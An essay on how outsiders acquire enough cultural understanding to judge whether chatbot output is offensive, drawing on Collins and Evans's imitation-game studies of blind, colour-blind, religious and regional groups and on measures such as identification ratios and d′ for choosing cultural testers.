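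Jokes are harder. A native can explain why an old joke is funny by supplying the politician's nickname or the advertisement it parodies, and that knowledge is relational. Judging whether a new joke is funny or cruel takes collective knowledge. Collins illustrates this with a *Star Trek* episode in which an android learns a dance from one demonstration and then improvises flawlessly. He finds the learning believable but not the improvising, because whether a new step counts as improvisation or as foolish, dangerous or ugly depends on the partner, the place and current fashion, and nothing suggests that the android has any feeling for these. An outsider learns to judge new jokes by hearing many jokes succeed and fail in front of people who know one another.

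Of the five, deciding when a polite phrase is a threat is the most collective. "Give my regards to your brother" is ordinary courtesy from a cousin but can be a threat from a man the brother owes money. A native can usually say whether one such remark was a threat, and often why, but she cannot give a rule that settles the next case. Henry and his colleagues found the same pattern when they interviewed patients. One was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than her last one. She could easily state her verdict, but Henry thinks nobody could derive a formula from such verdicts that would predict which doctors patients will like. An outsider can therefore collect verdicts by asking, but must spend a long time among natives before she can give reliable ones herself.

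A native would explain the seat by the stove if asked, but even learning about it depends partly on spending time with local people. The tester needed some feeling for how people in the district talk about old men before the phrase could strike her as odd. Asking is quick only for someone who already suspects something, and that suspicion comes from the slower kind of learning.

### Whom to talk to, and who will correct the mistakes

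Collins and Evans require the learner to talk with the people who practise what is being learned. For a culture, this means more people than a tester might expect. A friend in Jakarta knows mainly her own neighbourhood, generation and religion, and the grandchildren of strike-breakers will tell the story of a strike differently from everyone else. A few dozen acquaintances who disagree with one another would probably teach an outsider more than one devoted teacher.

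Some natives are also much better to learn from than others. Collins and Evans say that practitioners differ in interactive ability (how well they deal with other people) and reflective ability (how well they can examine what they know). Where these abilities are poor, the practitioner's interactional expertise stays latent, meaning that she has it but it does not show in conversation. The same abilities should help the learner. Collins's model of expertise treats individual ability as a separate dimension from amount of exposure, because some people are better at being socialised than others. He does not measure the difference, so he cannot say how many years of exposure a gifted learner saves.

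Collins's remark about people watching each other work suggests a method. Henry's team video-recorded routine visits to the doctor, then interviewed the doctors and patients about what they had been thinking, using the recordings as prompts. Several patients recognised features of their own way of talking for the first time. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things people had failed to notice during the visit. A tester and a native could do something similar by separately marking the same fifty chatbot answers, then discussing their disagreements. The native would learn what needs explaining and the outsider which questions she had not thought to ask. The evidence comes from laboratories and clinics, so the method is promising but unproven for cultural testing.

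People learning a culture need their mistakes corrected, and adults get little useful correction. Taber objects that Collins overstates the role of instruction by others in learning to ride a bicycle, because riders learn mainly from the bicycle, which falls over when they get it wrong. Mistakes in foreign traffic are also fairly easy to notice, but polite people rarely point out social ones. A guest who makes a tasteless joke may get a smile and no second invitation, and go home believing that the joke went well. An outsider needs at least one friend who is willing to be rude and tell her about such mistakes, while children have many such friends.

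Commoncog reports Collins's observation that collective knowledge, the hardest kind to put into words, is the easiest for people to pick up, because they absorb it from birth without noticing. Relational knowledge is the hardest to pick up, because it depends on someone deciding to share it. That order fits children better than it fits a woman who moves to a new culture at thirty, because she already has manners from home that feel to her like ordinary decency.

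An outsider learning a culture is like a student entering a speciality. Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, observes that fluency in English is unremarkable in England, where nearly everyone has it, but a valued accomplishment in France, though the skill is the same. Similarly, the ordinary tact of a Jakarta shopkeeper is specialist knowledge in Oslo, and an outsider needs years of deliberate effort to acquire it.

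### How many years

Nobody seems to have directly measured how long an adult takes to learn to judge offence as reliably as natives do, though researchers have measured several related things.

The best-known figure for how long this takes is Collins's own. He passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade of deep immersion, and in a later test he scored nearly as well as a panel of specialists and clearly better than physicists from other fields. A decade was enough for him, but he may have been ready earlier, since nobody had tested him after two years or five. He had also been studying the field as a sociologist since 1972, and counting from then, he took more than ten years.

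Collins and Evans compare Collins's case with others. Blind people are deeply immersed among the sighted for a lifetime. Men and women are also immersed in each other's lives for a lifetime, but less deeply, and the chronically ill have a good part of a life of immersion. Most fieldworkers have one or two years. Collins and Evans do not say how much exposure is enough, and Collins does not adopt the popular figure of 10,000 hours of practice. He would rather test what a person can do than count the hours.

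Most outsiders start with the language, and estimates of how long that takes are firmer than those for other cultural knowledge. The Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows about 900 class hours, or 36 weeks, for an English speaker to reach professional working proficiency in Indonesian. For Japanese it allows about 2,200 hours over 88 weeks. These figures are for motivated adults in full-time classes, and a diplomat who reaches this level can conduct business but is still far from catching an insult in a toast.

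Very few adults learn a second language so well that they are indistinguishable from native speakers. For *Age of Onset and Nativelikeness in a Second Language* (2009), Niclas Abrahamsson and Kenneth Hyltenstam recruited 195 native Spanish speakers who had learned Swedish and thought they might pass for Swedes. Native judges listened to recordings of them. Most of those who had begun Swedish before the age of twelve passed, but only a small minority of those who had begun later did. The researchers then gave 41 of those who passed ten demanding language tests. None of the late learners scored within the native range on all ten, and only a few of the early ones did. The study is good evidence that an adult learner will probably always differ from natives somewhere in the language. It does not show that the difference matters for testing AI systems, which does not require passing as a native.

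Research on people who move abroad mostly measures how they feel. *The U-Curve on Trial* (Colleen Ward and colleagues, 1998) followed 35 Japanese students in New Zealand, questioning them within a day of arrival and after four, six and twelve months. Their difficulties were greatest on arrival and eased afterwards, contrary to an old theory that newcomers start out elated, sink, and then recover. This is encouraging about how soon daily life becomes manageable, but the students were reporting their own difficulties, and someone who had stopped noticing her mistakes would also report fewer problems.

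Training courses are a quicker way to learn whatever a teacher can put into words. In the "culture assimilator", which the psychologists Fred Fiedler, Terence Mitchell and Harry Triandis described in 1971, the trainee reads about an awkward encounter between people from two cultures, chooses among several explanations of what went wrong, and learns why each is right or wrong. It suits relational knowledge because the people who wrote it have already asked the questions that the trainee would not have known to ask. Mark Morris and Chet Robie (2001) pooled the research on cross-cultural training for employees sent abroad and found modest average effects. Training had a correlation of roughly 0.2 with performance at work and 0.1 with adjustment, though results varied a good deal between studies. Correlations of that size make a course worth taking but give no reason to think it could replace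 living in the culture.

The five years that *CulturALL* required of its near-native annotators therefore rest on its builders' judgement. This research doesn't support five years over three or eight. A developer would do better to follow Collins and test the person, since one outsider may have spent five years in Indonesia among Indonesian in-laws and another in an office of Norwegians.

### Why the learning does not last

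Collins and Evans call interactional expertise parasitic when a person can speak the language of a practice but doesn't take part in it. Practitioners keep the language alive by using it in what they do. Someone who only talks has no practice to keep her usage accurate, so without regular contact with practitioners her version of the language would wither or become distorted. Goddiksen disputes this. Collins and Evans find the objection unconvincing but say their own claim still needs testing.

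One of the two losses the claim covers is forgetting. Harry Bahrick (1984), in *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore*, tested 733 people who had learned Spanish at school, some of them fifty years earlier. Their knowledge fell for the first three to six years and then held steady for up to thirty more, although they had barely used it. School Spanish is mostly vocabulary and grammar, and a sense of when a compliment is sarcastic may fade faster. Still, the result suggests that people keep much of what they learn well.

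A learner's knowledge can also go out of date even if she forgets nothing, because the culture changes after she leaves. In October 2021 a television reporter at an American motor race said that the crowd was chanting "Let's go, Brandon" in honour of the winning driver. The crowd was in fact swearing at President Biden. Later that month a congressman ended a speech in the House of Representatives with the phrase, and his listeners knew what he meant. An outsider who had lived in Ohio for ten years and flown home that September would have marked it as a cheerful remark about sport. One sentence of explanation would correct her. This is typical of slang and politics, which change fast, but much of the change is relational, so a person can catch up by reading or asking. Slower shifts, such as a term of respect gradually becoming disrespectful, are harder to notice from abroad because nobody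 announces them.

Staying in contact with a culture does not completely prevent a person's knowledge of it from going out of date. *No Country for Old Members* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil et al., 2013) examines how people wrote in two large online communities of beer reviewers. Newcomers adopted the community's current expressions. Later their own language stopped changing, while the language of the community around them continued to change. The study measured the words that people used, and long-standing members may well have understood new expressions that they never typed. Even so, it makes it likely that a native who emigrated twenty years ago also has out-of-date knowledge, like the outsider who flew home, though the native has more old knowledge to draw on.

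An outsider who learns a culture therefore still needs to talk with natives, though she doesn't necessarily need them to approve each verdict. Collins, for example, needed physicists to talk to but could argue with Barish on his own. Groups need this contact even more, because only an individual can be fluent in a language without taking part in its practices. If a testing team in Oslo were made up entirely of fluent outsiders who talked about Indonesia mainly with one another, they would slowly develop their own version of Indonesian culture, and they wouldn't notice because they would agree with each other.

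A fairly simple study could show how often the team would need fresh contact. It would recruit outsiders who had lived in a country for the same length of time and had left one, three or ten years ago, some of whom had kept in touch with friends there. They would judge newly written remarks alongside current residents. If Collins and Evans are right, those who had kept in touch should do better at every interval, and the gap should widen with time.

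## How an imitation game measures understanding

Collins and Evans needed a way to check how much of a practice someone has learned through talking about it. They adapted a parlour game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. In the game, a hidden man and a hidden woman answer written questions, the man pretends to be a woman, and a judge tries to tell which is which. Turing proposed replacing one hidden player with a computer to test whether a machine is intelligent. Collins and Evans used human players to test how well members of one group understand another.

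### Players and procedure

The simplest game has three players from two social groups and takes about an hour. The judge and the real member belong to the group whose culture is in question, and the pretender comes from the other group. The judge types a question, the other two answer, and she compares their answers without knowing who wrote which. A judge from the district where the stove remark comes from might ask how people there talk about an old man who no longer runs the family shop. The real member can repeat what people say, but the pretender has to guess unless they have heard such talk.

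Judges write their own questions, usually six to eight. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, explain that they ask for questions about experiences the judges believe only their own group has, and for questions that draw out examples, details or reasons. They also tell judges to weigh how well each player understands the culture, and discourage them from looking for signs of lying. The judge records her verdict, her confidence in it and her reasons after each pair of answers, and again at the end for the whole conversation.

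The players may sit in one room or in different countries. In small games they email a "postman", who removes the names and passes the messages on. Larger games run on software. Because waiting for typed answers is slow, each player takes part in three games at once, as judge in one, pretender in another and real member in the third.

The organisers don't need to know the culture, because the players choose the questions and judge the answers. For games in Poland, the Cardiff team hired English-speaking Polish researchers to find players, translate the instructions and check the questions. A developer in Oslo could likewise measure how well an outsider understands a culture that nobody on its staff knows, provided it could find good judges.

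Studies with hundreds of players split the game into four steps. A few live games produce sets of questions and the real members' answers. About 200 people from the other group each answer one set as pretenders. Software pairs each pretender's answers with those of the real member, which makes about 200 conversations. Some 50 new judges read eight conversations each, so two judges read each conversation. This saves effort when members of the group are hard to find, but the new judges can't follow up on a suspicious answer.

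If the judges fail to spot a pretender, she may understand the group very well, or the judges may have asked poor questions. The researchers therefore also run the game with the groups' roles swapped. In the "identify condition", they expect the judges to catch the pretender. In the "chance condition", they expect the pretender to know the other group's talk so well that the judges can only guess. If judges catch pretenders in the identify condition, the game can at least expose some pretenders.

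### Scoring the verdicts

The identification ratio summarises the verdicts in one number:

identification ratio = (right verdicts − wrong verdicts) ÷ all verdicts, including undecided ones

Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), a page about the team's research project, uses this name for the result of a set of games. Collins and colleagues publish the result as a "pass rate", which is one minus the ratio, as a percentage.

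Suppose judges give 100 verdicts, of which 55 are right, 25 are wrong and 20 are undecided. The ratio is (55 − 25) ÷ 100 = 0.30, and the pass rate is 1 − 0.30, or 70 per cent. A ratio of 0 means the judges did no better than guessing, and 1 means they were always right. A negative ratio means they mistook the pretender for the real member more often than they got it right.

Undecided judges do not distort the result as long as their guesses would have split evenly. If the 20 had been made to choose and had split ten and ten, the count would have been 65 to 35 and the ratio still 0.30. If most of them would have guessed correctly, the ratio overstates how well the pretender did. A reader needs all three counts, because different sets of verdicts can produce the same ratio. Thirty right, none wrong and 70 undecided would also give 0.30.

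Luck also affects the ratio. If the 100 verdicts are independent, a measured ratio of 0.30 means the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.13 and 0.47. Collins and colleagues give a rule of thumb that, with 200 conversations, a difference of 10 to 15 percentage points between two pass rates is probably more than luck.

### Colour, pitch and sight

Collins had tried in the late 1980s to use imitation games to show that women are better than men at detecting men who pretend to be women, but he failed. Collins and Evans later blamed a noisy design, and reasoned that men and women probably know each other's lives too well for a difference to show up easily.

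In 2004 they began again, this time with interactional expertise in mind, and tested abilities that people cannot acquire through talk. Their subjects included colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, who can name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), by Collins, Evans, Rodrigo Ribeiro and Martin Hall, reported that judges could not distinguish people who were well socialised in a group's language from people who also had the group's practical experience, but could distinguish people who were not well socialised.

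It matters which group does the pretending, because groups hear very different amounts of each other's talk. A colour-blind man has heard all his life that ripe tomatoes are red and that certain colours clash, so he can answer questions as if he saw what other people see. People with ordinary colour vision seldom hear colour-blind people talk about how they choose ripe fruit, so they should do worse at pretending to be colour-blind. People with perfect pitch are also a small minority, so someone without it has had little chance to learn how they talk about what they hear.

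The blindness game followed the same reasoning. Players exchanged text messages, and the blind players had been blind from a very early age. The pass rate was 86 per cent for blind people posing as sighted and 13 per cent for sighted people posing as blind. If these are pass rates as Collins and colleagues define them, the identification ratios are 0.14 and 0.87. With no undecided verdicts, sighted judges would have been correct about 57 per cent of the time and blind judges about 93 per cent.

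An outsider who has never lived among Indonesians is like the sighted player asked to pass as blind. Years of conversation with Indonesians should make her more like the blind player, who grew up surrounded by sighted people's talk.

The game has weaknesses, however. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Modified Imitation Game* that some players served in several roles, so a judge could use what she had learned in the role of real member. The analysis also treated all the results as independent. Reversing the direction is an imperfect control, because it changes the judges as well as the pretenders. Blind judges caught sighted pretenders, but this doesn't show that the sighted judges were good at spotting pretenders. A stricter control would give the same judges some pretenders who ought to fail.

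### Collins among the physicists

Collins has also sat the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another specialist, and nine other specialists read both sets of answers. They knew that one set came from Collins and had to say which. Collins reports in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) that seven could not tell and two picked him as the physicist. Nobody identified him correctly, so the identification ratio is (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or about −0.22. *Nature* reported the result in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects that the test was not a hoax, because he did understand what he was talking about.

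Collins and Evans list several ways the organisers had made the test easier for him. The organisers banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. They also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance. The editing and the lack of personal questions seem fair in a test of physics.

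The ban on mathematics is more contentious. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objects that a mathematical problem would have exposed the sociologist at once. Collins and Evans answer that physicists don't calculate when they talk in meetings or referee papers. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, describes high-level committees at America's National Science Foundation whose members at most reported the results of calculations. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work. Both sides may be right, since committees do little of the field's work. The test covered what physicists say to one another, so Collins's pass doesn't show whether he could have checked their calculations.

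Seven undecided judges are also hard to interpret. Collins may have been very good, or the questions may have been ones that any well-read person could pass. In 2015 he ran a second test that could distinguish these explanations. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, set eight new questions, including whether a detector could disentangle two signals from merging neutron stars that arrived a second apart. The respondents were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work on the field, and Collins. Markers graded all 72 answers in random order, from 1 for "does not know GW physics" to 4 for "knows GW physics", so each person could score at most 32.

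| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three physicists from neighbouring fields | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
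| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists gave Collins 25 points, their own colleagues an average of 27, and the neighbouring physicists only 19. The markers could therefore easily tell other physicists from their colleagues, though they could barely tell Collins from them. The 2006 test lacked this control. This newer test is still small, with one pretender like Collins and four expert markers.

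The second test also bears on another claim in the Physics World review, that a physicist from a different field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test. Physicists from neighbouring fields averaged about 2.4 points a question, just above "unconvincing", although one of them had attended seminars on the subject for years. This is evidence against the reviewer's claim as far as knowledge of the field is concerned. But refereeing also means checking calculations and data, and the second test, like the first, involved no calculation.

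### Written reports in place of live play

Arsal and colleagues kept the pretending but dropped the conversation. They asked eight blind people, seven of them blind from birth, and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and to say their thoughts aloud. Each did this once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. The researchers transcribed the 32 descriptions and showed them one at a time to 221 judges, who decided whether each was genuine or a pretence, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

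The descriptions suggest what the sighted pretenders lacked. One pretender described listening for traffic, looking for the button and waiting for the beeps. A blind person describing a real crossing used the kerb to line up with a guide dog, and exaggerated each movement so that drivers turning right would notice.

The researchers scored the judges with signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell a signal from noise. A judge's hit rate is how often she says "genuine" to genuine descriptions, and her false-alarm rate is how often she says it to pretended ones. Her sensitivity, written d′ and read "d prime", is:

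d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A judge who accepts 69 per cent of the genuine descriptions and 31 per cent of the pretended ones scores 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. A judge who accepts 84 per cent and 50 per cent also scores 1, because she tells the two kinds of description apart equally well but says "genuine" more readily. The theory measures that readiness separately, as response bias. A judge who accepts everything scores 0. Arsal and colleagues estimated sensitivity with a statistical model that allows for differences between judges and between descriptions.

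| Judges | d′ when sighted people posed as blind | d′ when blind people posed as sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 sighted people with little contact with the blind | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Blind judges were best at catching sighted pretenders, as expected. Unexpectedly, sighted judges could also catch blind pretenders, which contradicts the earlier finding that blind people pass as sighted. Only blind judges failed to detect blind pretenders reliably.

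The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A judge with no leaning either way and a d′ of 0.67 would be right about 63 per cent of the time, which is an identification ratio of about 0.26. The ratio in the earlier game was probably 0.14. The comparison is rough, because judges in a live game see two answers side by side. Sighted judges seem to have done a little better than chance in both studies, and the newer study collected enough verdicts to show that this was not luck. A finding that pretenders are "indistinguishable" therefore depends partly on how many judges the researchers ask.

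Arsal and colleagues suggest that the blind may lack something that talk can't supply. A sighted person can shut her eyes and get some idea of blindness, but someone born blind can't try out sight. This is Dreyfus's side of the argument over whether understanding requires bodily experience. But if shutting one's eyes helped much, the sighted pretenders should have been hard to catch, and blind judges caught them somewhat more easily than sighted judges caught the blind pretenders. The format probably matters too, since the researchers set a single question and judges couldn't follow it up. Length may have given some pretenders away, since genuine descriptions by blind people averaged 338 words and sighted imitations of them 184. But length can't explain how sighted judges caught the blind pretenders, whose descriptions were about as long as genuine ones.

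The mobility specialists are the closest these experiments come to outsiders who test AI systems, because they judged text and had spent an average of 13 years teaching blind people to get about safely. They were better than the other sighted judges at spotting sighted pretenders, but the difference was not statistically significant. Arsal and colleagues had not calculated beforehand how many judges they would need, so the study may have been too small to detect a real advantage. Still, the specialists scored below the blind judges despite their years of professional contact, so a developer should not assume that a long career working with a culture teaches someone to judge as its members do.

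### What a pass tells a developer

Most imitation games produce only group averages. A pass rate of 70 per cent could come from a group in which everyone is fairly convincing, or from one in which seven people in ten always pass and the other three never do. A developer choosing a tester needs to know how convincing each applicant is.

Testing one person properly takes many verdicts. If judges who must choose would spot a certain pretender 60 per cent of the time, a ratio of 0.20, it takes about 100 independent verdicts to distinguish that ratio clearly from guessing. Collins's result is strong evidence that specialists could not easily tell him from a colleague, but with only nine verdicts, it can't rule out that they would have caught him a little more often than not over a longer series.

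The quality of the judges matters even more than their number. In Collins's second test, the two social scientists who knew little about the field gave every group between 17 and 20 points, so anyone could have passed as an expert to them. Scientific training alone was not enough. Two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern later marked the same answers, and one gave almost random scores. Similarly, the blind judges could not detect blind people pretending to be sighted, because they knew sight only as the pretenders did. Outsiders who certify one another's knowledge of Indonesia would be in the same position.

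Even with good judges, passing the game shows only that someone can answer questions convincingly. A tester also has to notice things that nobody has asked about. For example, an outsider who can explain how people in the district talk about old men may still overlook the mention of a seat by the stove in a toast written by a chatbot.

Collins scored almost as well as the specialists when he answered the questions, but his marking shows that someone who can do this may still fail to recognise a correct answer. He gave the specialists 23 points where their colleagues gave them 27. He attributes part of the gap to strict marking and one careless grade, but in two cases he marked them down because his own knowledge was out of date. One question asked which kinds of noise a detector avoids by going underground. Collins thought mainly of shifts in gravity caused by wind moving the air, so the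 physicists' answers looked wrong to him. Over the previous ten years they had concluded that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem. He had to make many inquiries before he accepted that they were right.

Collins considers recognising a good answer nearly as strong a sign of understanding as giving one. For cultural testing it is probably the better sign, since a red-teamer spends much of her time judging what a machine has written. A developer could give applicants chatbot answers that several natives have already marked as harmless or insulting, ask them to flag the insulting ones, and work out each applicant's d′. One applicant might flag 90 per cent of the insulting answers and 80 per cent of the harmless ones, and score about 0.4. Another might flag 70 per cent of the insulting answers and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, and score about 1.8. The first applicant catches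 more insults only because she flags nearly everything.

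## Whether people can pass as members of another culture

Colour-blind people and gravitational-wave physicists do not make up a culture in the way Indonesians or Hausa speakers do. Sociologists in Cardiff, Helsinki and Berlin have also run imitation games between religious, regional and ethnic groups, which are closer to the cultures a tester has to understand. In all of these games the two groups lived in the same country, and often in the same city.

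### Posing as a Christian in seven countries

In the largest set of games, students who were not Christians tried to pass as active Christians. *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research* (Evans, Collins and colleagues, 2021) reports twelve visits to universities in seven European countries between 2011 and 2013. More than 2,300 pretenders answered questions that active Christians had written, and other active Christians judged the answers.

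The team expected high pass rates in Italy and Poland, where religion is so visible that even people without a faith pick up its language, and lower rates in the five more secular countries. They sorted the countries using surveys, including one that asked people how important religion was in their lives.

| Where the game took place | People in that country who called religion important | Pass rate, first visit | Pass rate, second visit |
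|---|---|---|---|
| Palermo, Italy | 75% | 99% | no visit |
| Wrocław, Poland | 85% | 93% | no visit |
| Budapest, Hungary | 38% | 84% | 59% |
| Cardiff, United Kingdom | 40% | 74% | 61% |
| Helsinki, Finland | 45% | 65% | 64% |
| Trondheim, Norway | 33% | 57% | 38% |
| Rotterdam, Netherlands | 30% | 24% | 17% |

The two most extreme results fit the expectation. In Palermo, right and wrong verdicts almost balanced, so the judges did about as well as guessing. In Rotterdam, they caught most of the pretenders, who lived in the same country and spoke the same language.

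The team had not expected such a low figure and worked with a Dutch colleague to explain it. Rotterdam lies close to the Dutch "Bible Belt", where orthodox Protestants have their own schools, newspaper and political party and socialize mostly with each other, so other Dutch people rarely hear them talk. This explanation is plausible, but the team thought of it after seeing the result and did not establish how many of the judges came from that region. The team also lists the Rotterdam Christians as Lutheran, but the closed community it describes is Calvinist.

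The results in the middle of the table were less steady. When the first visit to Budapest gave 84 per cent, the team sent the same transcripts to judges in Pécs, a Hungarian city they thought more traditional, and got a similar figure. A year later, new games in Budapest gave 59 per cent. Evans and colleagues treat the first result as an outlier, and for Trondheim they put more weight on the figure that matches their prediction. That is a poor way to choose, since the games were supposed to test the predictions. Because the pass rate can move by 20 points in a year, it can distinguish Palermo from Rotterdam but not Cardiff from Helsinki.

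### Whether minorities have an advantage

Collins and Evans claim that members of a minority imitate the majority better than the majority imitates them. They explain this by the minority's greater exposure to the majority, and they give the same explanation for why colour-blind people can pass as people with normal colour vision.

Their evidence comes from games played in both directions. *Imitaatiopeli vuorovaikutuksellisen asiantuntemuksen ja yhteiskunnallisten jakojen tutkimusvälineenä* (Arminen and Simonen, 2015), a Finnish article on using the game to study social divisions, reprints the identification ratios, where 0 means chance.

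| Minority | Ratio when the minority posed as the majority | Ratio when the majority posed as the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind people | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| People with perfect pitch | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Gay people | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Active Christians | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Between men and women the ratios were 0.10 and 0.16, a difference that could easily be luck.

The figure of 0.68 for people posing as Christians may be too high. The later games in Cardiff gave pass rates of 74 and 61 per cent, or ratios of only 0.26 and 0.39. For Helsinki, Arminen and Simonen give a ratio of 0.65, while Evans and colleagues give pass rates of 65 and 64 per cent, or ratios of about 0.35. Somebody has probably mistaken a pass rate for a ratio, so the Christians' advantage may be much smaller than the table suggests.

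Arminen and Simonen accept that the scores are lopsided but dispute the reason. They studied the live games played in Helsinki in 2013. Active Christians judged 20 of these and were right in 14, unsure in two and wrong in four. Non-religious students judged another 20 and were right in eight, unsure in six and wrong in six. The ratios are 0.50 and 0.10, though with so few games a gap of that size could still be due to chance. Segersven, Arminen and Simonen (2020), in *Exploring Groupness*, worked with 20 active Christians and 19 non-religious people.

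The transcripts are more useful than the counts. Christian judges knew to ask what grace meant to the players, or which event in the Bible Christianity could not do without. The real Christian named the resurrection, and the pretender named Abraham's sacrifice of his son. Another pretender claimed to go to church youth evenings to discuss life with other people. The judge, who helped run such evenings every week, knew that people mostly sang, played games and chatted about ordinary things.

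Non-religious judges had no questions like these, because non-religious people have so little in common. Some were atheists, and others were church members who never went to church. One judge asked why the players did not want to be active in the church. The real non-religious player answered that it cost money and brought little benefit, and the judge took this for a believer's caricature of a materialist. Arminen and Simonen add that a pretender can fit her answer to whichever sort of unbeliever the question seems to assume, while a real unbeliever has to answer as the sort she is. They conclude that the game shows only that it is easier to pose as a non-Christian, not that Christians understand other people better.

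Arminen, Segersven and Simonen (2019), in *Active and latent social groups and their interactional expertise*, generalize this into a distinction between active and latent groups. Members of an active group maintain it, partly by using talk to keep its boundary. A latent group is only a category that people fall into. The abstract concludes that the minority's greater expertise is "proven to be illusory", but gives no figures.

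The Cardiff team partly agree. Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Groups and Individuals*, write that a pretender can succeed either because she has had a lot of contact with the group or because its members vary so much that many answers sound right. Their evidence that variety matters comes from 84 games between men and women, in which some players worked alone and others in teams of two or three. Pretenders of both sexes did worse when teams had written the questions and the real members' answers. A team has to agree on an answer, which removes individual oddities and makes the group look more uniform. The teams may also have written better questions.

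Even so, "proven" is too strong. If non-religious Finns are easy to imitate, the game can't measure how well Christians understand them, but Christians may still understand them very well. The religion games also give Collins and Evans some support. In both Palermo and Rotterdam the judges were active Christians, who should have known what to ask. Pretenders passed in Italy, where about 6 per cent of people call themselves atheists or agnostics, and failed in the Netherlands, where 49 per cent do. Arminen and his colleagues could reply that Catholics in Palermo don't need to guard a boundary, while orthodox Protestants near Rotterdam do. These results fit both explanations, because a group that keeps itself apart also talks less to other people.

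Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having foreign students newly arrived in Helsinki also pose as non-religious Finns, with someone correcting their Finnish. If the students passed as easily as the Finnish Christians, non-religious Finns would be easy to imitate. If they failed, the Christians must have learned something from living among non-religious Finns.

### East and West Germans

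In *Abwertung als Katalysator der Identitätsbildung*, Daniel Kubiak of Humboldt University in Berlin describes games he ran with 84 players in Berlin, Bremen and Rostock, in which young East and West Germans imitated each other. He treats East Germans as a minority because they are poorer on average and hold few of the country's top posts, and he expected them to be the better imitators.

Kubiak describes the results but gives no pass rates. The West Germans found the game hard to play. They could think of very few questions that a West German could answer and an East German could not. The East Germans found it easier to imitate and to invent questions, and they more often caught the imitators from the other side.

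Exposure would explain this, since West Germans have long dominated public talk about the East. The idea of an active group would also explain it. In separate discussions, Kubiak found that West Germans hardly thought of themselves as West German, and those in Bremen saw themselves as northerners. A student in Cologne remarked that people who are the norm do not notice anything special about themselves. But students in Rostock complained about a television comedian's constant jokes about the East, and one said she felt she belonged to the East mainly when somebody else disparaged it. In *East German Identity*, Kubiak (2019) traces this identity to the participants' parents and to the way other Germans talk about the East. He concentrates on participants born between 1990 and 1995, who lived little or none of their lives in a divided Germany.

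For red-teaming, this means that a tester from Germany may not be from the relevant part of the country. A developer who wanted to know whether a chatbot's jokes about Rostock were insulting would be unwise to rely on a tester from Cologne.

### Finnish Somalis and Finland-Swedes

Sociologists in Helsinki chose two minorities with opposite social positions. Somalis arrived in Finland as refugees in the 1990s, and by 2016 the country had almost 20,000 Somali speakers, less than 1 per cent of the population. Finnish researchers place them at the bottom of the country's ethnic hierarchy. Finland-Swedes, who speak Swedish, make up 5.4 per cent of the population and are about twice as likely as the general population to hold elite positions.

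*The Native Finns and the Finnish Somali* (2018), a conference abstract, describes games with 20 majority Finns and 20 Finnish Somalis. A companion abstract, *Native Finns, Finnish Somali and Finnish Swedes* (2018), describes games with 40 majority Finns, 20 Finnish Somalis and 20 Finland-Swedes. Neither abstract includes results or states who imitated whom, so they do not show whether Somali players passed as majority Finns. The full study of the Somalis is in *Acculturation Among Finnish Somalis* (Segersven, Arminen and Simonen, 2023).

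Most Finland-Swedes speak both Swedish and Finnish fluently. *Searching for lasting biculturalism* (Segersven, 2024) used the Finland-Swedish games to examine whether members of this minority could also show competence in both the majority's culture and their own. The question matters to anyone who learns a culture through its language.

According to the abstract of *Searching for lasting biculturalism*, which gives no scores, Finland-Swedes and the Finnish-speaking majority have merged in their values and experiences but remain separate in knowledge and style of language. Finland-Swedes looked just like the majority in cultural competence, except within what Segersven calls an "ethnic enclave institution". He is pessimistic about two cultures lasting side by side in the same people, even though this minority has the money, standing and will to keep its own.

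Speaking two languages therefore did not give the Finland-Swedes two full cultures. They had thoroughly learned the majority's culture, and little of a separate one showed outside an institution of their own. Their knowledge of Finnish culture can't simply be credited to their Finnish, because they also grew up in Finland, with Finnish-speaking neighbours, workmates and news. A Norwegian who learns Indonesian at evening classes in Oslo gets the language without any of this. The case suggests that people who live together come to share a culture even when their mother tongues differ, but it leaves open how much of a culture someone learns by studying its language far away.

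Finland-Swedes who move to Sweden already speak Swedish. Young migrants interviewed for *Att passera som svenskspråkig* (2025), a study of passing as a Swedish speaker, nevertheless had to adapt their speech and manners, and the majority still decided who passed, though this concerns acceptance more than knowledge of the culture.

### What carries over to a researcher abroad

Most of the pretenders in these games had a big advantage over a foreign researcher, because they had grown up in the same country as the people they imitated and usually spoke the same first language. Some had taken part in the group's practices. One non-religious player in Helsinki had been to a church confirmation camp and left the church only as an adult. A pass rate of 99 per cent in Palermo shows what such people can pick up in twenty years without trying, but it doesn't show how well a foreign researcher would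 do after three years of Italian lessons.

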